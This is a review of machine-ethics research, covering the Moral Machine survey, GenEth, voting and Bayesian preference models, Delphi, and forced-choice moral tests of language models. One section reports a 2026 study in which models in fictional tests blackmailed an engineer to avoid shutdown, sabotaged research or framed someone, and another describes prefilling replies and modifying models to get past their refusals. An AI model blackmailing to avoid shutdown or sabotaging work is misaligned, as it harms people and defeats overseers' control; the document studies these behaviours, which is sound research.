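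Another weakness of blame is that it responds to things that cannot make an act right or wrong. Giving a machine a hobby doesn't make its racist photo labels any worse. The difference between humans and robots in the mining case is harder to dismiss, because there may be good reasons to hold machines to different standards. A robot has no fear to overcome, for example, and its makers can decide in advance how it will respond. But a survey showing that people apply different standards doesn't show that they are right to, so someone still has to argue for those reasons.

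Awad and colleagues largely accept this. They write that policymakers should not treat their data as the final word, and that the public need not be the main judge of ethical policy. But they argue that policymakers need to know what the public thinks even when they intend to overrule it. A government that forbids cars from favouring children should be ready to explain why, and to face the anger when a car kills a child to save an adult. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development similarly argues on its *Moral Machine* page that such experiments can help manufacturers and regulators understand what might undermine trust in driverless cars.

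This is a reasonable use of a survey, and the status result is a good example. People's choices favoured the rich, but their explicit answers favoured equality, so a company that learned only from their choices would probably have built a car that offended its own customers. To predict a backlash, however, researchers need to know how people will react to real crashes. The Moral Machine's visitors knew exactly who would die and what kind of people they were, information that no car could have. Awad and colleagues add that opinions may change once cars have killed identifiable people, and they offer their results as a baseline for measuring that change.

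Near the end of the paper, they go further than this modest defence allows, describing machine ethics as a chance for a community to decide what is right and then make sure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". A community could reasonably decide this after argument and public consultation, which they say they hope to encourage. Answering 13 crash scenarios involves neither, yet other researchers have already used the answers to train systems that make the decisions themselves.

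## Systems that learn from judged dilemmas

To train a program on judged dilemmas, some researchers ask a few ethicists for verdicts on a handful of cases, and others collect the choices of thousands or even millions of ordinary people. The learning method has to suit the data, since six cases are too few for most statistical methods and a million people will not all agree on a set of rules.

### Principles from a handful of cases

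Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe a program of that name that develops ethical principles together with an ethicist. (The two had earlier helped to write Jeremy and W.D.) The ethicist enters cases one at a time, with a verdict on each, and GenEth looks for a principle that fits them all. It uses these building blocks:

- A feature is anything ethically relevant about an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. An integer records how far the feature is present (positive) or absent (negative).
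- A duty is an obligation to maximise or minimise one feature. An integer records how far an action satisfies or violates it.
- An action is a tuple, or ordered list, of these integers, with one for each duty.
- A case compares two actions. It consists of the numbers for the better action minus the numbers for the worse one.
- A principle is a set of alternative tests. Each test sets a lower bound on the difference for each duty, and one action is preferable to another if the comparison passes at least one test.

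In their main example, a car has to decide whether to take control from its driver. In Case 1, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should leave the driver in control. In Case 2, the driver keeps drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, so the car should take control. At this stage there are three duties, each to maximise something.

| | Preventing a collision | Staying in lane | Respecting the driver's autonomy |
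|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: take control | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Case 1: leave the driver in control (better) | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 1: difference** | **0** | **0** | **2** |
| Case 2: take control (better) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Case 2: leave the driver in control | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Case 2: difference** | **0** | **2** | **−2** |

GenEth starts with a single test that every comparison passes, because each lower bound is −2, the lowest possible difference. Case 1, which is (0, 0, 2), passes, as it should. But the reverse comparison, (0, 0, −2), also passes, which would make taking control preferable. The program therefore raises the bounds until the reverse comparison fails. Raising the autonomy bound to −1 is enough, so the principle after one case is that an action is preferable if it is at most 1 worse for the driver's autonomy.

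Case 2 breaks this principle. The right answer, (0, 2, −2), fails because −2 is below the bound of −1, and the wrong answer, (0, −2, 2), passes. No single test can fit both cases. To let Case 2 through, the bound on autonomy would have to be −2 and the bound on staying in lane no higher than 0, and the reverse of Case 1 would then pass too. GenEth solves the problem with two alternative tests:

1. The difference is at least −1 for staying in lane and at least −1 for autonomy.
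2. The difference is at least 1 for staying in lane.

Case 1 passes the first test, Case 2 passes the second, and the reverse comparisons fail both. Roughly, the car should leave the driver alone unless taking over would keep it in its lane.

This technique, inductive logic programming, searches for general rules that accept all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, and it can work with very few examples. An engineer can also look up which test the car's action passed and which case that test came from.

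GenEth can also detect contradictions. If the ethicist enters two cases with the same numbers but opposite verdicts, either one verdict is wrong or the cases differ in a way the numbers leave out. The ethicist then has to change a verdict, add a feature or allow a wider range of degrees. This may be the most useful thing about the program, because it makes ethicists spell out distinctions they might otherwise leave vague.

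After six cases, the driving example had five duties and five tests, and an action was preferable if it passed any one test. Three of the tests required it to do better by at least 1 at staying in lane, at preventing a collision, or at preventing imminent harm to people. The fourth required it to do better at keeping to the speed limit and be at most 1 worse at preventing harm. The limit on harm came from a case about a driver speeding to a hospital. The last test ignored preventing a collision and accepted any action that was at most 1 worse on each of the other four duties.

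These tests fit all six cases, but one can easily find a seventh that they handle badly. Suppose the driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car could take over and hold its lane. Taking control passes one test because it does better at staying in lane, while leaving the driver in control passes another because it does better at preventing harm. Each action therefore counts as preferable to the other, so under the principle, hitting the child and steering around the child are equally good.

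Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything such a car would face. If an ethicist entered the swerving case, GenEth would tighten the tests until they gave the right answer. But the ethicist has to think of the case first, and the program gives no warning about cases that nobody has entered.

### The Ethical Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can think by having a judge try to tell it from a person in a typed conversation. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser adapted this into a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about morality and the machine passes if the judges can't reliably identify it. However, judges could identify a machine because it is more ethical than people are.

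Anderson and Anderson name that paper as the inspiration for their Ethical Turing Test, which does not require the machine to imitate a human. The machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if enough of its choices match the ethicist's. The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas: reminding patients to take medicine, asking patients to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

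Five ethicists each answered all 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88 percent) agreed with GenEth's principles. One ethicist never disagreed with the program, and the others disagreed 3, 3, 4 and 7 times. A majority agreed with it on every question.

The score is less impressive than it looks because about 60 percent of the questions came from cases that GenEth had learned from, and its method guarantees that it gets those right. These questions could only test whether other ethicists shared the verdicts that the researchers had entered. The one ethicist who agreed with GenEth on every question also worked on the project. Without that person's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85 percent.

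Anderson and Anderson think they could raise the score by rewording the questions to point more clearly to the relevant features. This would probably work, but it would also weaken the test. An ethicist may disagree with the program because of a feature it lacks, and questions that direct attention to the features it has would hide this.

The researchers also hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They read the majority agreement on all 28 questions as a sign of consensus, but the published totals suggest otherwise. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. Since the project's own ethicist never dissented, the four independent ethicists were split two against two on those six questions. By the researchers' standard, a machine should arguably not have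 decided these questions, which made up about a fifth of the test.

Disagreement was greatest over whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are unlikely to leave such a sensitive decision to a machine anyway. That is reasonable, but if machines may act only where ethicists agree, GenEth will not settle the famous dilemmas, because ethicists are divided on them. It is better suited to ordinary conflicts, such as whether to remind a patient again to take a pill, where people mostly agree about particular cases but nobody has written down the rule.

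### A vote among a million models

Other researchers see disagreement as a reason to hold a vote. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that a machine doesn't need agreed principles if it can work out what the public would choose. They used 18,254,285 choices that 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine made between two outcomes of a crash. Their system decides only when the car has no technical way of avoiding the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

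A crashing car has no time to poll a million people, and nobody has voted on the exact crash it faces. The researchers therefore built a model of each voter that can give an answer about any crash. They describe an outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many girls, doctors and dogs die, whether the victims are passengers, and whether they were crossing legally. Each voter has a weight for each number. If *x* and *z* are two outcomes and *β* is the voter's list of weights, then

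probability of choosing *x* over *z* = Φ(*β* · (*x* − *z*))

The dot means multiplying each difference between the outcomes by its weight and adding the results. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the total into a probability, so 0 becomes 50 percent, 1 becomes 84 percent and 2 becomes 98 percent. The learning program picks the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

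The system then averages the weights of all 1.3 million voters. In a crash, the car uses these average weights to score each option and takes the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that this option would also win, or at least tie for first place, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Most familiar voting rules meet these conditions, so there is no need to argue about which one to use.

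But the theorem applies to votes that the averaged model generates, and averaging can change the result. Suppose three voters choose between A and B. Two lean towards B with a score of −1, so each has a 16 percent chance of choosing A. The third leans strongly towards A with a score of 3 and is almost certain to choose it. Support for A averages about 44 percent, so B should win the vote. But the average score is +1/3, so the car chooses A, because averaging scores lets a voter with strong and consistent preferences count for more than one vote.

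Noothigattu and colleagues compared the averaged model with a simulated vote among the individual models on 3,000 test cases. The two picked the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten, so averaging is a good shortcut for the vote. These figures measure how often the two methods agree, not how accurately they predict what people want. The researchers could not check the result against the public's real decision, because nobody knows what 1.3 million people would choose in a new crash.

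Noothigattu and colleagues roughly gauged how well the models learn by testing them on simulated voters whose true weights they knew. The learned weights produced the right collective winner 84.3 percent of the time with 30 answers from each voter, and 92.4 percent of the time with 100. The simulated voters had only ten weights each, while the real voters had 23 and had given about 14 answers on average, which is too few to determine the weights. The researchers accept that the individual models may be inaccurate but expect much of the error to cancel out over so many voters.

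They make a similar case for voting, quoting an argument by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) builds on the same two steps of learning and voting, and goes further by looking for voting rules that come close to an approximate ethical truth. Averaging removes random mistakes but not those that most people share, and the Moral Machine's visitors shared a preference for saving people of high status.

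Averaging also treats real disagreement as noise. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) gives the example of two people who both want fewer deaths, but one would rather sacrifice pedestrians and the other passengers. If their weights are equally strong, the average keeps the shared preference and cancels the opposing ones. If slightly more people favor saving pedestrians, they win every otherwise equal case. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores a remedy. It fits one model to each country and lets the countries vote on 100 decisions in a row, under rules designed to give smaller groups a fair share of the results.

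The approach looks more convincing when applied to problems other than car crashes. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 percent accuracy. These people knew the problem well and were affected by the result, neither of which was true of most visitors to the Moral Machine.

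This approach also suits kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors. Rachel Freedman and colleagues asked 289 online workers to compare eight simplified types of patient and turned the answers into weights. Their program used the weights only to choose between matchings that helped equally many patients, so public opinion never reduced the number of transplants. The weights still need careful interpretation. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if 90 percent of people would put a young patient before an old one, treating the young patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much.

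### Learning about one person from the group

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, found a better way to cope with having few answers from each person. They assumed that people in the same country or culture have similar values, which let them use everyone's answers to learn something about each individual.

Their model first translates the characters in a crash into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts as female and as a doctor. Each person has a weight for each feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. If *U* is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

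probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*))

The probability is 50 percent when the options are equally good (*U* = 0) and 88 percent when swerving is better by 2.

So far this is much like the voting system, except that the model treats each person's weights as a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on the group's average weights. The model is called hierarchical because individuals belong to groups, and Bayesian because it starts with an initial estimate of the weights and revises it as answers come in. When a person has given few answers, the estimate of their weights stays close to the group average, and as they give more, it moves towards what their own choices suggest. The model also estimates which weights go together. If people who value infants highly tend to value pregnant women highly too, an answer about an infant is evidence about both weights.

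Kim and colleagues tested the model on people who had completed a session of 13 dilemmas. It learned from each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. Its accuracy rose as the group grew from 4 to 128 people, while a version that learned from each person's answers separately didn't improve. The model was also more accurate than versions that ignored individual differences. The researchers report the accuracies only in a graph.

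The model also predicted hesitation. In 22,451 answers from 1,727 Americans, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predicted probability was closer to 50 percent. The model had not used response times to learn its weights, so this result is evidence that the weights reflect something about how people think.

Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, rebuilt the model with data from a German laboratory study, partly out of concern that visitors to the Moral Machine had treated it as a game. In the study, about 200 people drove a virtual car and had to choose which of two lanes to steer into, hitting whatever was there. The rebuilt model predicted their choices with 82 percent accuracy. The participants had also rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should come before protecting others. When Sivill used these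 ratings to set the model's initial assumptions, accuracy rose to 85.5 percent, although the gain varied a lot between parts of the data.

The assumption of a bell curve is harder to defend. It implies that most people's values lie near the group's average, and Sivill got better predictions by loosening it. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated populations whose values followed lopsided distributions. A neural network, which makes no assumption about the distribution, did better than the Bayesian model on these populations. Giving the network eight answers from the person whose choices it was predicting made no significant difference, so it did well by learning about the population rather than the individual.

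### The limits of a weighted sum

Both systems that learn from the Moral Machine add up weighted features, so every feature trades against every other at a fixed rate. If a person has a weight of 1 and a dog a weight of 0.1, the system will save eleven dogs instead of one person. The Moral Machine presented only small groups, so its data couldn't show whether anyone accepts that trade. GenEth uses alternative tests rather than a weighted sum for a similar reason. Anderson and Anderson had proved in earlier work that fixed weights can't capture some of the ways duties interact.

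A weighted sum also makes it hard to ignore a feature completely. Suppose that nine voters in ten give gender a weight of exactly zero and the tenth slightly favours women. The average weight then slightly favours women, and even that slight preference makes the car kill the men every time two groups differ only in gender. Bigman and Gray found that nearly everyone would rather have the car treat men and women equally, but a system that always picks the option with the highest score can't do this unless its designers remove gender from the list of features.

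Noothigattu and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a car should consider gender or profession at all. They also note that their features leave out the probability and severity of injuries, which a real car would have to consider. The designer, not the voters, therefore makes the moral decision of which features to include. The researchers hope to add ethical and legal principles over time and to use voting to decide whatever those principles don't settle.

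The features are also the main obstacle to using these models on other kinds of dilemma. Kim and colleagues suggested that a model might learn values from one kind of dilemma and apply them to others, but left this for future work. Sivill tried the method on 20 more varied dilemmas, including some about coma patients and bear attacks. Features such as "passenger" and "crossing illegally" do not apply to a bear attack, so Sivill had to design new ones. Accuracy improved with up to seven features and then fell, and with eleven the program failed to converge on an answer. The new model learned from answers to the new dilemmas, so the study did not test whether values learned from one kind of dilemma carry over to another.

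### Everyday judgements instead of dilemmas

People can describe a situation to a language model in words, so it needs no list of features. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) present Delphi, a language model that judges short descriptions of behaviour. They took a model already trained on common-sense questions and trained it further on 1.7 million judgements by online workers. Most of these judgements concern everyday situations, such as helping a friend, and involve no dilemma.

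Delphi's answers change with small differences in wording that a fixed list of features would miss. It classifies killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. It also classifies throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

On new examples from the same collection, Delphi gave the correct judgement 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3, then a leading language model. Training on moral judgements helped a great deal at the time, but the gap is partly due to Delphi having learned from the same kind of examples in the same format, which GPT-3 had not. Delphi's score can't be compared directly with the 82 percent for Sivill's model, because predicting that people approve of helping a friend is much easier than predicting how one person will choose between two deaths.

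Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of how people judge, and leave open whether those judgements are right. They compare it to half of the method of the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics should revise theories to fit common judgements and also reject common judgements that conflict with justice. Delphi draws only on common judgements, and its makers report that it is inconsistent and picked up social biases from those judgements.

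Everyday judgements have a clear advantage over dilemmas as training data because they cover far more of life. A system trained only on crash dilemmas has no evidence about lying, rudeness or broken promises. But someone can know that lying and hurting people are both wrong without knowing what to do when the truth will hurt. Delphi's score gives little information about such conflicts, and later researchers tested language models on real-life dilemmas separately.

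Jiang and colleagues mention work by other researchers that used Delphi's judgements to steer programs playing text-based adventure games towards socially acceptable actions. Delphi judged the actions, but a separate program carried them out. Whether a system that learns to judge well will also act well itself is a separate question.

### From giving advice to acting

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on that question. The researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Earlier tests had put models from several companies in charge of tasks in fictional settings, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wanted to know which kind of training would prevent such behaviour, including in situations nobody had thought to test.

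Researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in three tests in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To reduce this misbehavior, they generated thousands of similar situations in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way of achieving it, then trained it only on the responses in which it behaved well.

They also tried a second, less direct set of training data, in which a user asks for advice about an ethically difficult situation. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The model only talks in this data, whereas in the tests it acts for itself and uses software tools. The amounts of training text below are in tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model processes.

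| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

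Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. Training on the advice worked as well as training on the best of the test-like data, with about 1/28 as much text, even though it gave the model no practice in the behaviour that the tests measured.

The difference also appeared in a broader automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on test-like scenarios lowered misbehaviour in the tests but didn't reduce it on separate audits. They consider this kind of training risky because the tests no longer reveal the problem, most of which remains. A company that trained its models on published dilemmas and then reported their scores on similar ones would face the same risk.

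A further experiment suggests that the quality of the answers mattered more than the dilemmas. To create the advice data, Claude drafted each question, revised it, answered it, and rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour was about 2 percent when Claude skipped revising the questions, hardly different from the full method, but 19 percent when it skipped rewriting the answers, almost as high as with no added training.

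Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail without using dilemmas, by training a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 percent to 19 percent. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were specifically about blackmail. The researchers suspect that the advice and the stories both work because they explain why some actions are better than others, but they say they don't fully understand the effect. Most of the experiments used small and medium-sized models, and the audits covered a limited range of misbehaviour.

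Most of these situations are also temptations rather than moral dilemmas in the sense used in machine ethics, because one option is wrong and another only requires giving something up. A model that is about to be shut down can accept it without violating any norm, and a user who is tempted to evade oversight can usually decline. The results are good evidence that a language model can apply lessons from advice to its own conduct in such situations. They are much weaker evidence about what a model would learn from the switch case, where every option violates a norm and the training data would have to include a verdict that many people reject.

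## Forced-choice tests of language models

A researcher can test a language model on a dilemma by typing it in. Most such tests are forced choices, which allow only the listed options, with no way to refuse, ask a question, delay or propose something else. Turning the reply into a measurement is harder, because a model answers in words, may answer differently the next time, and may react to morally irrelevant details of the wording.

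### How a reply becomes a choice

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for dealing with these problems. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 1,367 short scenarios with two actions each, based on ten rules of common morality such as "do not kill" and "do not deceive". In 687 of them one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of accelerating. The other 680 are ambiguous. In one, your terminally ill mother is in constant pain and asks you to help her die.

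The researchers put each scenario to a model as follows:

1. Write the question in three styles, which ask the model to pick A or B, to repeat the action it chooses, or to compare the two actions.
2. Present each style with the actions in both orders, which makes six forms of the question.
3. Ask each form several times (ten for an ambiguous scenario, five for a clear one), at a setting that lets the answers vary.
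4. Match each reply to one of the two actions using fixed rules.
5. Work out how often the model chose each action in each form, then average over the six forms.

This comes to 61,410 answers from each model. The repetition is necessary to distinguish a model that is undecided from one that tends to pick whichever option comes first. A model that chooses to refuse the mother's request nine times in ten when that option comes first, and once in ten when it comes second, averages 50 percent, the same as a model that is undecided however the question is asked.

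Scherrer and colleagues calculated two numbers to distinguish these cases. Uncertainty is the average entropy of the answers within each form, which is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly. Consistency is 1 minus the average divergence between the answers to each form and the overall average. The undecided model scores 1 on both. The model that favours the first option scores about 0.47 on both, below the researchers' thresholds of 0.7 for uncertainty and 0.6 for consistency, so they would class it as certain but inconsistent.

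The study tested 28 models, from small open ones to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. In the clear scenarios, most models usually chose the better action. The exceptions included some of the smallest models, and three small OpenAI models gave confident but inconsistent answers. Some bigger models also chose the worse action in scenarios about sport and games. At least seven models strongly preferred to fake a foul in basketball, deal themselves better cards from the bottom of the deck, or take a shortcut in a marathon.

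In the ambiguous scenarios, most models were uncertain, as the researchers had expected. But seven, including GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, usually clearly favored one option, by about 80 to 20 on average. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to agree with one another. All four chose not to help the mother die, and chose to continue a revolution that would cost lives but might bring freedom. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that this agreement comes from training on human feedback, but they didn't test this.

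The method handles refusals poorly. The researchers told reluctant models not to reply that a language model cannot answer moral questions, and excluded any invalid answers that remained. If a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, they recorded 0.5, so a model that firmly declined to choose would have looked undecided.

### Putting the Moral Machine to models

MoralChoice has no human answers to its ambiguous scenarios, so it can be used to record a model's choices but not to compare them with people's. The Moral Machine has millions of human answers, and its crash scenarios are easy to convert into text. Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), in *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, compared models from several companies with the site's visitors on nine preferences, measuring the effect of each feature as Awad and colleagues had for people.

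The latest and largest comparison is by Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*. It covers 75 configurations of models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek, with between 0.27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Each standard model judged 10,000 crashes, and models that reason at length before answering judged 5,000. Takemoto then calculated the distance between each model and the human average:

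*D* = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

Here *m* is the model's effect for each of the nine features and *h* is the human effect. Larger models were closer to people. The distance was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer, and halving the distance would take roughly a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounted for about half of the variation in distance between models. Reasoning at length also brought models closer to people, especially small models. After controlling for size, release date made no detectable difference, but nearly all the models came out in 2024 or 2025.

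Takemoto describes this as a scaling law for moral judgement, but it measures how closely a model's choices match those of visitors to one website. The human effect of age, for instance, was 0.49 in favour of the young. A model that always spares the younger group has an effect of 1, which is 0.51 away from the human figure, while a model that chooses at random has an effect of 0 and is slightly closer, at 0.49. A model therefore scores best when its choices are divided in the same proportions as the public's, which is sensible for simulating a population but an odd thing to want from a single car. A model also scores worse for ignoring social status, although visitors mostly said that status shouldn't matter.

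In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure to test whether a model's choices depend on the language of the question. They wrote 460 crash scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate, and presented the two groups in each scenario in both orders, which gave 98,440 questions. For each of six features, such as age or gender, they recorded how often a model spared the group they had chosen as the default, such as the young or women. The distance between these rates and the human ones could range from 0 to 2.45.

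Of the 19 models, only three versions of Llama 3 and 3.1 scored below 0.6, which is equivalent to differing from people by about 25 percentage points on every feature. GPT-4o mini scored worst, mainly because it tended to give the same answer every time. For example, some human visitors chose to spare pets over humans, but GPT-4o mini always spared the humans, which most people would not count as a moral failing.

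Answers varied with the language of the question. When asked in Georgian, Filipino or Maltese, Llama 3.1 70B sometimes spared animals over people, which it never did in most other languages. But smaller languages were not at a general disadvantage. The same model's choices were further from human preferences in Spanish (0.68) and English (0.58) than in Luxembourgish (0.37). Because the translations were automatic, some of the variation between languages may come from the translator.

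Refusals were a bigger problem here than in MoralChoice. GPT-3 declined to answer 12.1 percent of the time, and newer models did so much more often. They would usually choose between humans and pets, or between more lives and fewer, but avoided choosing by gender. To get an answer anyway, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's reply, up to the words "it should save", and had the model complete the sentence. They also modified four open models to refuse less, which brought the models' answers closer to the human ones.

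Forcing a choice is a reasonable way to uncover a model's hidden leaning, but it rules out equal treatment, which may be the best answer. When Bigman and Gray let people choose equal treatment, nearly everyone chose it in dilemmas about gender. A model that declines to choose between men and women may be closer to what people want than one that reproduces the forced choices people made in the Moral Machine.

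### Labels and paraphrases

All these results rest on the assumption that a model reacts to the dilemma and not to its presentation. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this assumption on earlier work and found that it often failed. Changing only the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" substantially altered models' answers. They concluded that the earlier findings about models' moral judgements could not be upheld.

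Jin and colleagues tested the effect of wording as well as order. They reworded each question five times for two Llama 3 models in 14 languages, and at least four of the five answers agreed in 75.9 percent of cases. Random answers would agree this often in only 37.5 percent of cases, so the models were responding to the content. But in about a quarter of cases, a change of wording could easily change whom the model chose to save.

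Sensitivity to presentation may also explain part of Takemoto's scaling law. If labels and order sway small models more easily, their choices will depend less on who is in the road, and all their measured effects will shrink towards zero. Their choices would then differ more from people's, even if they had learned the same values as the large models.

### Inaction and the word "no"

Some biases have a consistent direction. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared people with several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. In their first study, 285 Americans and the models answered 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In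 the other dilemmas, which set the greater good against a moral rule, the models were more inclined than the people to recommend doing nothing.

A second study, with 474 people, varied the wording so that "yes" sometimes meant acting and sometimes meant not acting. Unlike the people, most of the models also tended to answer "no". Such a model may advise against an action when asked whether to take it, and against refraining when asked whether to refrain. The researchers found both biases again in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. They compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training is the likely source of the biases.

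Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that this work used only 13 pairs of scenarios to measure omission bias, and they built a larger test from the ambiguous scenarios in MoralChoice. In one, you have hit a deer with your car, and you are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your word, and the question is whether you will have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times means not intervening, whether the deer lives or dies as a result.

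The table shows how eight models answered 218 such pairs.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
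| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Tossing a coin would produce the same outcome in half of the pairs, so the first three models were at best barely more consistent than chance. In each of the three families with two sizes, the larger model was less biased towards inaction. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the opposite bias and often intervened both times.

These rates overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues selected the scenarios to produce it. They had a model answer 657 pairs in the roles of five kinds of moral philosopher, such as a utilitarian or a follower of Kant, and kept the pairs on which these roles firmly disagreed. The eight models answered "no" both times in about 30 percent of the selected pairs on average, but in about 17 percent of a random sample from the full set.

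The design also cannot distinguish a model that favours the word "no" from one that favours inaction, because "no" means doing nothing in both versions of the deer question. Cheung and colleagues' second study had addressed this problem. The difference matters because rewording the question could avoid a bias towards "no" but would not remove a bias towards inaction.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to think first. Reasoning step by step, or stating a relevant moral principle before answering, reduced the bias towards inaction on average, although it also made some models more likely to intervene both times. But models more often answered "no" both times when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, or when they had to imagine the reversed situation. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to an answer early may use the rest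 of its reasoning to defend it.

### Stories that should not matter

People's moral behaviour can depend on trivial features of their surroundings. In some experiments, people were more helpful near a pleasant smell, such as cinnamon rolls, and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (February 2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues tested whether language models are similarly affected. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, and put one before each moral question. A pleasant story might describe a quiet Saturday breakfast, and an unpleasant one a drunk man with a foul smell who grabs your sleeve at a station. After a story, the question began with "Later" to show that the story was over.

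Shaw and colleagues tested the stories on four models. With MoralChoice, the model had to choose an action for itself. With 500 situations from Norm Bank, a collection of judgements about everyday behaviour, it had to decide whether someone else's action was good, acceptable or wrong. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling many replies. The table gives the average probabilities.

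| Model | Better action in clear cases: no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story | Verdict "wrong" on others: no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |

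The most striking result in the clear cases is Llama 3.2 3B's fall of 30 percentage points, but this is a very small model and the other three barely moved. It also fell 21 points when given a neutral story, such as one about brushing one's hair after a party, so most of the fall was unrelated to unpleasantness, and extra text of any kind seems to have confused it.

The models' judgements of other people are stronger evidence. After an unpleasant story, all four models were much more likely to call someone else's behaviour wrong, while neutral stories did not have this effect. Even GPT-4.1, the most capable of the four, shifted its judgements by about 31 points. Gemma 3 4B condemned almost everything, so it no longer distinguished good behaviour from bad.

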